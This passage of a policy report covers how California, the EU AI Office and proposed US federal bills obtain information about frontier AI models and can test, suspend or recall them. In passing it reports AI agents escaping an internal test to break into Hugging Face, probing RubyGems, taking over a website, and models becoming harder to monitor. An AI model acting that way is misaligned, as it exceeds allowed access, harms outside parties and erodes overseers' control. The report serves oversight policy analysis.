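| Voluntary disclosure | Whenever the company chooses, or never | Whatever the company chooses |
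| Testing agreement, as in Britain | When the company gives them access, usually shortly before release | Their own test results |
| Proposed federal rule of 2024 | Probably in May, after a notification in April and 30 days to answer questions | The developer's results, with a chance to ask more |
| California's SB 53 | By about 1 June on the default schedule, if the company treats the test as part of a risk assessment for internal use; otherwise by 1 August | A summary |
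| China's filing system | Only if the company offers the model to the Chinese public, and perhaps not even then | Mostly tests of content |

OpenAI told the public about Astra before release, earlier and more openly than SB 53 required. A less willing company could have said nothing until August. Reporting under the proposed federal rule would not have been especially fast either, but officials would have heard about the training run itself much earlier, perhaps before it started. They could also have asked follow-up questions, which SB 53 does not provide for.

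The law can still make a voluntary announcement more credible. Once SB 53 was in force, OpenAI could have been fined for a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk from Astra, unless it had reasonable grounds for the statement and made it in good faith. The main weakness is that nobody has to check the result, so a developer that tested its model badly could honestly report a low score.

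So far, voluntary arrangements have produced more useful evidence about frontier models than legal duties to report, including results from government testers and detailed accounts of incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and test summaries, but they were already publishing many of these. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this modest start, arguing that evidence from SB 53 can guide later laws when nobody yet knows which rules would work. It also recommends that California improve its testing and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

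In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed one law on certifying independent organisations to assess AI models and another that creates a register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed that month and led to recommendations in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), these would widen incident reporting, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and allow the state to order an emergency shutdown.

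Someone other than the developer would then check a test like the one in the example before it reached officials. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A federal law could still override any new state law, and by its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

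## The EU AI Office and its powers over AI developers

The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the test results behind a developer's summary, whereas California's emergency office can only read the summaries that developers send it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses such a request. It can also demand access to a model or have a company withdraw one from the European market. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. By early December the Commission had announced using only the mildest of them, the request for information.

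### A part of the Commission

The Commission created the Office by a decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law, and placed it inside DG CONNECT, the digital policy department that had helped run AI Watch. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, quotes the Act's definition of the Office as a "function" of the Commission. The Office is not a separate agency, and the Commission takes the formal decisions on orders and fines. The commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, usually announces them.

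The Office has a firmer legal basis than the British institute or the US centre, because EU legislation sets out its tasks and a new commissioner cannot cancel them by announcement. It is less protected from the Commission's other aims, which include getting Europeans to use more AI. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Office briefed the Act's advisory forum, a group of companies and civil society organisations, on its enforcement and its efforts to promote innovation. At the same meeting it reviewed recent AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which is the kind of monitoring Whittlestone and Clark had in mind.

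National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on AI products, and this system has been slow to start. Marcelin counted only eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. Only the Commission oversees general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, so the Office can supervise frontier developers without waiting for the other 19 states.

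The Commission selected a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the Office. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. If the panel suspects that a model poses a serious risk across the EU, it can send the Office a "qualified alert", which gives the Office grounds to test the model. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, and it buys some technical help from contractors.

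### What developers must send without being asked

The earliest notice a developer must give depends on training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer, which EU law calls the provider, must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before the model is finished. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

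The Office receives details of the model later, under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it is the easiest way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety chapter asks a developer to send the Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains which risks the company looked for, how it tested for them and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has not. Christoph notes that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information.

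Developers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents "without undue delay". In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions that had adopted such a duty for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counting from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

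- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model or a model copying itself out of the company
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm

California allows 15 days to report nearly all incidents. The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that a near miss can oblige a company to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report. But the company does not have to send an incident report for a near miss, so the Office may hear about it late and indirectly.

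The Code and the Commission's reporting form, described in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, both state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case, but it protects the company much less than a safe harbour would, since a victim can still sue.

The invented developer described earlier finished a worrying test on 1 March and released its model on 1 August. The AI Office would probably have known before March that the model was coming. But the Office would have been entitled to the test result only around the day of release, in the Model Report, unless it had asked earlier and the developer had agreed that the Act already applied.

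### The four articles

| Article | What the Commission can do | On what grounds | Safeguards for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and any other information needed to check compliance | Its own initiative, or a justified request from the scientific panel | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Test a model through an interface or by deeper technical means, including the source code | The information from Article 91 is insufficient, or the model may pose a systemic risk | The Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states sit |
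| 93 | Require a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary; an order to reduce a systemic risk must follow worrying results from a test | The company can offer commitments instead |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, including a refused request or a misleading answer | The company can reply first and appeal to the EU's Court of Justice |

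The Office can use its powers in stages. For example, if it reads a Model Report and doubts that the developer tried hard enough in testing to make the model hack, it can hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue, then request the test records under Article 91. If the records do not resolve its doubts, it can demand access to the model under Article 92 and appoint outside experts to repeat the test. The Commission can require better safeguards under Article 93 if the new test shows a serious risk. If the company offers to add them itself, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, which often end with such commitments.

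Article 92 comes closer than any other Western law to the "white-box" access that Apollo Research asked for in May, because it allows access through technical means beyond the ordinary interface. It sets no minimum or maximum length for a test. The powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, as Stan (2026) noted the day after they took effect in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

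Stan also reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but that is less certain. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers disagree about how far the exemption goes. A developer could cite it to object to early testing by the AI Office.

### A year of duties without enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market that day have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce the duties began on 2 August 2026.

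During that year the Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. In its guidance on the change in August 2026, the European Commission called these talks "a first tool of choice" and said that they would continue and perhaps intensify, and that it would use formal powers where they were not enough. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the Office very cooperative in this period.

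Cooperation had mixed results. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, using the Commission's form. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many had given only sketchy information or none. The public could see this failure because the summaries are published, but it could not judge the safety documents that developers sent to the Office in confidence.

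When enforcement began, the Office opened three reporting channels that do not depend on what a developer chooses to send. One takes complaints from the public, and another takes complaints from companies that build products on another developer's model and believe that developer has broken the rules. The third lets people who work with a developer report possible breaches confidentially, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. An engineer who doubts a Model Report could use this third channel, whereas California's special protection covers only some safety staff.

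### The requests of 24 August

Three weeks after gaining its powers, the Office sent its first formal requests under the title "Simple request for information". *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. Most of the letters were about copyright and went to companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions on the subject.

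Some developers of the "most advanced" models also had to answer questions about safety. Virkkunen did not name them, but told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and buildings, so that neither people nor AI systems can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

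The answers to these questions would show how carefully a company guards its models. The Office would still rely on Model Reports, which the companies write themselves, to judge how dangerous the models are.

In May, Christoph had suggested that the Office routinely send requests to every signatory of the Code, to find weaknesses before something went wrong. The Office sent its copyright letters widely, but on safety it skipped some developers because, Virkkunen said, it had been in very close dialogue with them for months. This saved work for a small unit but left the Office without answers to the same questions from every frontier developer, which it would need to compare them or measure change a year later.

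Article 101 allows a fine for ignoring a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission would in practice send a second request first, and a company would risk a fine if it ignored both.

By December, the public could judge the answers only by what the Commission did next. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyberattacks by their AI systems. The Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Some of the requests may not have been new, because the subjects Virkkunen listed at a summit in Dublin that month (security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use) were the same as in August.

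In November, four months after the best-known incident, the Commission still did not have a full count of the others, and it asked both companies for more information. A spokesperson cited in Uuk's newsletter said the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which parts of the EU they had affected, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

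### Mythos Preview arrived before the powers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, 117 days before the Commission could compel developers to give it access to their models. The Office could ask Anthropic questions, because the company already had duties under the Act and had signed the Code. But if Anthropic had refused to let it run tests, the Office could not have acted until August. The British institute, which has no legal powers, had tested the model by agreement months before August.

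The powers might not have settled the matter even if they had begun a year earlier. Most of the Act's duties depend on a developer placing its model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for use or distribution as part of its business, even free of charge. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. The Act probably applied if any of them used it in the EU, but if none did, Anthropic had a good argument that the Act did not apply. In September, when the powers were in force, the Commission would not discuss which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

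American policy was a further obstacle. The June export restrictions also shut out the EU. In September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only. The Office's power under Article 92 had been in force for a month by then, but it was tied to the European market and so did not clearly cover a model that nobody in Europe could buy.

Developers are most likely to limit access to models they consider dangerous. The Office therefore has weaker rights over these models than over widely sold products, even though an early warning would be most useful for them. A negotiated agreement like Britain's could fill part of this gap, and the Act does not prevent the Office from seeking one.

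### Who told Brussels about Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", as Yicai reports, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

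The Commission disagreed. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before each case became public. Anthropic had just disclosed its own incidents. Euractiv also reports that OpenAI notified the Office formally. Benifei was therefore probably wrong about the order of events, but the Commission has not said how long before the announcement it heard from OpenAI, and a call on the same morning would fit the official's words. His broader complaint holds up better, because the victim detected the attack first and the Office found out when OpenAI chose to tell it.

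It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Anselm Küsters of the think tank cep argues in *Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story* (2026) that it probably did not. The escape happened in an internal test, which Article 2(8) exempts, and the duty to report incidents applies to developers of models on the market. He sees this as a structural gap, since developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous abilities before release. He proposes that the Commission clarify, through the Code or new guidance, how companies should report incidents from such tests.

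OpenAI had not released the more capable of the two models, but GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, pointed out. A developer that loses control of a model already on the market can less easily claim that the Act does not yet apply to it. Article 2(8) also excludes "testing in real-world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase refers to planned trials and fits an accidental escape poorly. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), the legal scholars Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only an unreleased model would be the hardest case for the Office.

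Less dramatic incidents have already gone unreported. In May, OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made this public in September and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no incident report.

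Euractiv reported in the same article that OpenAI filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into their own message board. Hennis had written ten days earlier that it did file one. He may have been thinking of the Hugging Face report, and Euractiv's account is more recent and based partly on statements from the Commission. If Euractiv is right, the Office received a formal report on one of three incidents. OpenAI may have been right not to report the other two, because the Act's definition of a serious incident is vague about severity and neither caused obvious serious harm. But both happened in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack, and were valuable warnings for a monitoring body because they showed that OpenAI's agents were acting on outside websites in ways the company had not noticed or had not disclosed.

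The Commission's language became tougher after these cases. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that by mid-October lawyers were openly disputing whether the Act covered the incidents. A company facing a fine would argue in court that it did not.

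### What the AI Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to simplify the Act, and the EU adopted it in 2026. The package postponed a large part of the Act but did not change the rules for frontier developers.

| Effect | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027 |
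| Delayed | The same rules for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Delayed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Unchanged | Duties of general-purpose model developers | 2 August 2025 |
| Unchanged | The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 and 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| Added | A ban on AI systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the person shown, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |

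The law firm Wilson Sonsini lists most of these dates in its WSGR Data Advisor. The delays mean that national authorities will receive information about AI in hospitals, schools and workplaces more than a year later than planned. They do not change what frontier developers have to send to Brussels.

The package also expanded the Office's role. Under the text being negotiated in May, the Office alone would supervise AI products whose maker had also developed the underlying model, and AI in very large online platforms or search engines. Christoph worried that this would stretch an already small team. The added supervision could also give the Office better information, because supervising a product such as ChatGPT can show what millions of people do with it, while a Model Report describes what a model can do in tests.

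The Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, wants the officials who enforce that law to connect their risk assessments with those of the AI Office. Otherwise, two parts of the Commission could ask OpenAI similar questions without comparing the answers.

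### Too cautious or too burdensome?

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, criticized the Office's caution in the autumn, saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In November three nonprofits, two other members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and withdrawals.

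The Office has good reasons to move slowly. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, and losing its first court case over Article 2(8) could weaken its powers for years. Christoph's comparison with the Digital Services Act is useful. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's duties taking effect, and platforms began to take the law more seriously even though none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. Four months without a fine is therefore normal. The Office's failure to announce any evaluation is harder to defend after a summer in which two developers lost control of models during tests. The Commission can evaluate a model without proving a breach, and doing so would give the Office practice before a more urgent case.

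The opposite complaint is that the Act holds back European companies while their foreign rivals face fewer rules. According to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises, fears about competitiveness slowed the Act's implementation, and von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, given the possible cost if other countries did not follow. The maximum fine can also be a larger share of turnover for small companies. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is a fixed €15 million rather than 3% of turnover, so a European start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover. The Commission has to set fines in proportion to the breach, but the maximum might still worry investors.

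European customers may pay a price as well, if the Act contributes to the delayed releases that Smith cited.

These complaints are mostly about parts of the law other than the safety duties. The copyright letters and the high-risk rules affect many European companies, and the EU has already postponed the high-risk rules. The safety duties apply only to the few developers, most of them American, that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations, and the signatories among them have agreed to produce the documents anyway. If the Office tested more of these developers' models, small European companies would face no extra paperwork and might even benefit.

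The November letter also asks the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored. This request is easier to meet than a recall and may be more useful. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, but staff at the AI Office must first notice that the answer is wrong.

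## Bills in Congress for a federal AI oversight body

No federal law gives a US agency the kind of powers over frontier developers that the EU's AI Office has. Members of Congress have proposed several such laws since 2023, but Congress had not passed any by early December 2026. The proposals follow four designs, which differ mainly in who would examine the models and what a developer would lose by refusing.

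| Design | Proposal | Host | Main effect | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New licensing agency | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | An independent body | Developers need a licence | Never became a bill |
| Office inside a department | Romney group's bill, December 2024 | Commerce | The office can block a release | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Office inside a department | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Commerce | Audits, incident reports and emergency suspensions | Not passed |
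| Mandatory testing | AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Energy | Developers that refuse tests cannot release a model | Not passed |
| Statute for the US centre | Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Commerce | The centre licenses private organisations that check developers | Sponsors introduced the frontier safety part separately |
| Statute for the US centre | Centre bill, June 2026 | Commerce, within NIST | A legal basis and a budget ceiling | Cleared a House committee |

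### A licence from a new agency

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. The subcommittee's chairman, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a short framework that September. It would have required a licence for companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. To get one, a company would have to register information about its models, test them before release and report incidents. The licensing body could audit applicants and would also monitor technical progress and AI's effects on the economy, including jobs, which was part of what Whittlestone and Clark had proposed two years earlier.

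The framework set no computing threshold and no budget, and the two senators never turned the licensing plan into a bill.

Licensing is the strongest way to obtain information, because a company that withholds it cannot operate. It also gives companies more reason to try to capture the agency. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than new rivals, and Altman's support for licensing made some critics suspicious. Hawley had told the May hearing that agencies usually end up captured by the industries they regulate, and had asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. The framework's strict conflict-of-interest rules for staff and its right to sue AI companies were meant to meet this objection. Blumenthal worried instead that companies would outmanoeuvre any new agency that lacked scientific expertise.

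### An office in the Commerce Department

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, both Republicans, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a narrower framework, covering only extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or meant for one of those fields. Sellers of large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were. Developers would notify the government when they began to build such a model and would need a licence to release it.

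The senators proposed that the oversight body could be a committee of existing agencies, part of the Commerce Department or the Energy Department, or a new agency. In December, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, they chose Commerce. Their bill, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, would have created an AI Safety Review Office there, led by a new under secretary. The office would have had the power to stop the release of a model with inadequate safeguards.

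They introduced it on 19 December 2024. That Congress and Romney's time in the Senate both ended on 3 January 2025. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so this one had two weeks to pass, mostly during the holidays.

### Compulsory tests at the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part before releasing a model and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. Those that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would test for loss of control and for use by hostile states or criminals. Within about a year the department would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would end after seven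 years unless Congress renewed it.

The Energy Department is a plausible host because it runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it already has supercomputers, secure buildings and scientists with security clearances. The programme would not have to negotiate over access and time, as Britain's institute often has. However, the bill banned release only by developers that did not take part, so a developer that took part could still release a model after a bad result. Holding several companies' model weights would also make the government an even more attractive target for spies than holding their reports.

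### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

The least ambitious proposal would write the existing US centre into law, so that an administration could no longer abolish or redefine it by announcement. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to do this, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call reported that the bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032.

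An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could appropriate less. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" for the centre's duties and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, along with another that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more money but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

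The centre would have about a quarter of the British institute's 2025 budget at $20 million, and slightly more than all of it at $100 million.

Obernolte had already used the larger figure in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft he released on 4 June with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more sponsors from each party. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, plus fees from the industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) puts the centre's current funding at $15 million, whereas Roll Call reports an appropriation of up to $10 million.

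The draft also expanded the centre's role. The centre would evaluate AI systems, "monitor AI progress" and license independent verification organisations, private bodies that judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. Trahan's office argued that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator and could use the same technology as the developers they check. The government would oversee the verifiers while the centre continued its own testing.

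Much of the rest of the draft resembles the modest pilots of 2021. The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics would add or improve questions on AI use in their regular surveys. The Labor Department would forecast employment two, four and eight years ahead in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, and keep a public record of the forecasts' accuracy. NIST would hold a competition to design benchmarks for AI's ability to do particular jobs. These measures would not require confidential information from developers, and they would show effects that tests of a model cannot.

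### How the FRONTIER Act works

The sponsors turned the draft's rules for developers into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as the House of Representatives text calls it, moves the work from the centre to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It places developers in three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of those below it:

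| Tier | Who belongs to it | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; summarise the risks of internal use every three months |
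| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The annual auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework. The verifier judges whether the framework is adequate in the first place.

Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models and spares start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it can also treat a laboratory with modest revenue as large. Suppose a laboratory earned $60 million in three years and spent $3 billion on development. The FRONTIER Act would treat it as large, but California and the June draft would treat it as small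 because they use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. A laboratory that had sold nothing would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier however much it spent, because a company must meet both the revenue and spending tests.

The bill's incident rules are stricter than California's. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical incident even if nobody is hurt, as does theft of its weights. If the models involved were above the computing threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours of realising what had happened, although the bill does not define "loss of control". It also includes little on containing a model during a test. Kelley (2026) reported in August, in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, that one of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on this after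 the attack.

The bill deals better than EU law with models that a company shares only with selected organisations. A developer could delay its public report on such a model for security reasons, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the day the first outside user got access. Under the bill, officials would have received Anthropic's risk assessments of Claude Mythos Preview by the time the company's partners received the model.

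One weakness of the bill as a monitoring scheme is that it lets the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but never lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models are likely to fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower it. The bill directs the Under Secretary to take such gains into account, so the one-way rule looks like a concession to industry, or possibly an oversight.

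The verifiers' standard is also hard to apply. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, with no agreed way to measure either. This matters because two honest verifiers could disagree, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

Finally, the bill would not give the government the right to test models with its own staff, and private verifiers would examine them. The Under Secretary must review every report a developer files, and can read the verifiers' full findings and order an extra assessment at any time. The bill does not mention the US centre or say whether the Under Secretary would use its results. Officials would learn more about the companies than they do now, but would still have little practice in measuring the models.

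### Power to stop a model

The FRONTIER Act goes furthest in an emergency. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, and the procedure would then run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, without warning if the danger is too urgent. It lasts up to 45 days.
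2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The decision could therefore come on day 40, five days before the order expires.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, with written reasons, for 90 days. Renewing it requires a fresh finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order normally stays in force meanwhile.

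Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The same section would also restrain the government, by creating the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration had improvised with export restrictions on foreign users of Anthropic's models. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the models from all users to avoid accidental violations, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, which cites the case as an example of the uncertainty that developers and governments face without a statute. The bill would give both sides a procedure with deadlines and a court, although a future administration might avoid it by giving a different reason for a restriction,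 such as competition with China.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject, has divided supporters of federal oversight more than any other issue. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In November Republicans were again promoting language to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year.

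The defence act for fiscal 2026 did not create a federal AI oversight body. It directed the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, but that committee advises the military and has no authority over developers. In December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

These attempts offered states little in return. Obernolte and Trahan proposed that Congress displace state laws on frontier safety and, in exchange, impose similar duties nationally. They presented uniformity as one of the main reasons for their draft, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Fifty sets of rules would burden developers, and a federal office can gather reports that would otherwise go to several small state offices. State attorneys general could still receive the reports and sue companies, so the federal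 government would not be "a single point of failure", in the words of Trahan's office.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". He argued in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn today's state rules from a floor into a ceiling, although states had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

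The two versions of the trade differ in ways that matter to both sides:

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Those that put new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting |
| End date | Three years after enactment | None |
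| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, with double back pay | No provision |

The FRONTIER Act's narrower wording would spare some state laws that the draft would have overridden. One example is California's requirement that developers of all sizes summarise their training data, at least where the summaries are unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Act would probably also leave state whistleblower protections in place. But Trahan's office had defended the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to keep working on the subject, and the July bill no longer puts that pressure on Congress.

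Carson's objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act than against the draft, because the Act requires more of developers than California or New York now does. The objection still applies to laws that states have yet to write. The independent testing that Governor Newsom's advisers recommended in November would fall within the areas where the bill forbids state laws. A state power to shut down a model might still be allowed, since it is not on the bill's list of forbidden areas.

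Neither camp has said much about a timing problem in the preemption clause. The clause has no starting date, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. The Commerce Department would then have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and large developers would have a year to publish federal frameworks. For some months, developers could have no working office to report incidents to. A court might avoid this by reading the ban on "new" obligations as leaving existing state laws in place. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the clause is aimed at statutes such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Congress could solve the problem by displacing each state duty only when its federal replacement takes effect.

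### Committees, money and the White House

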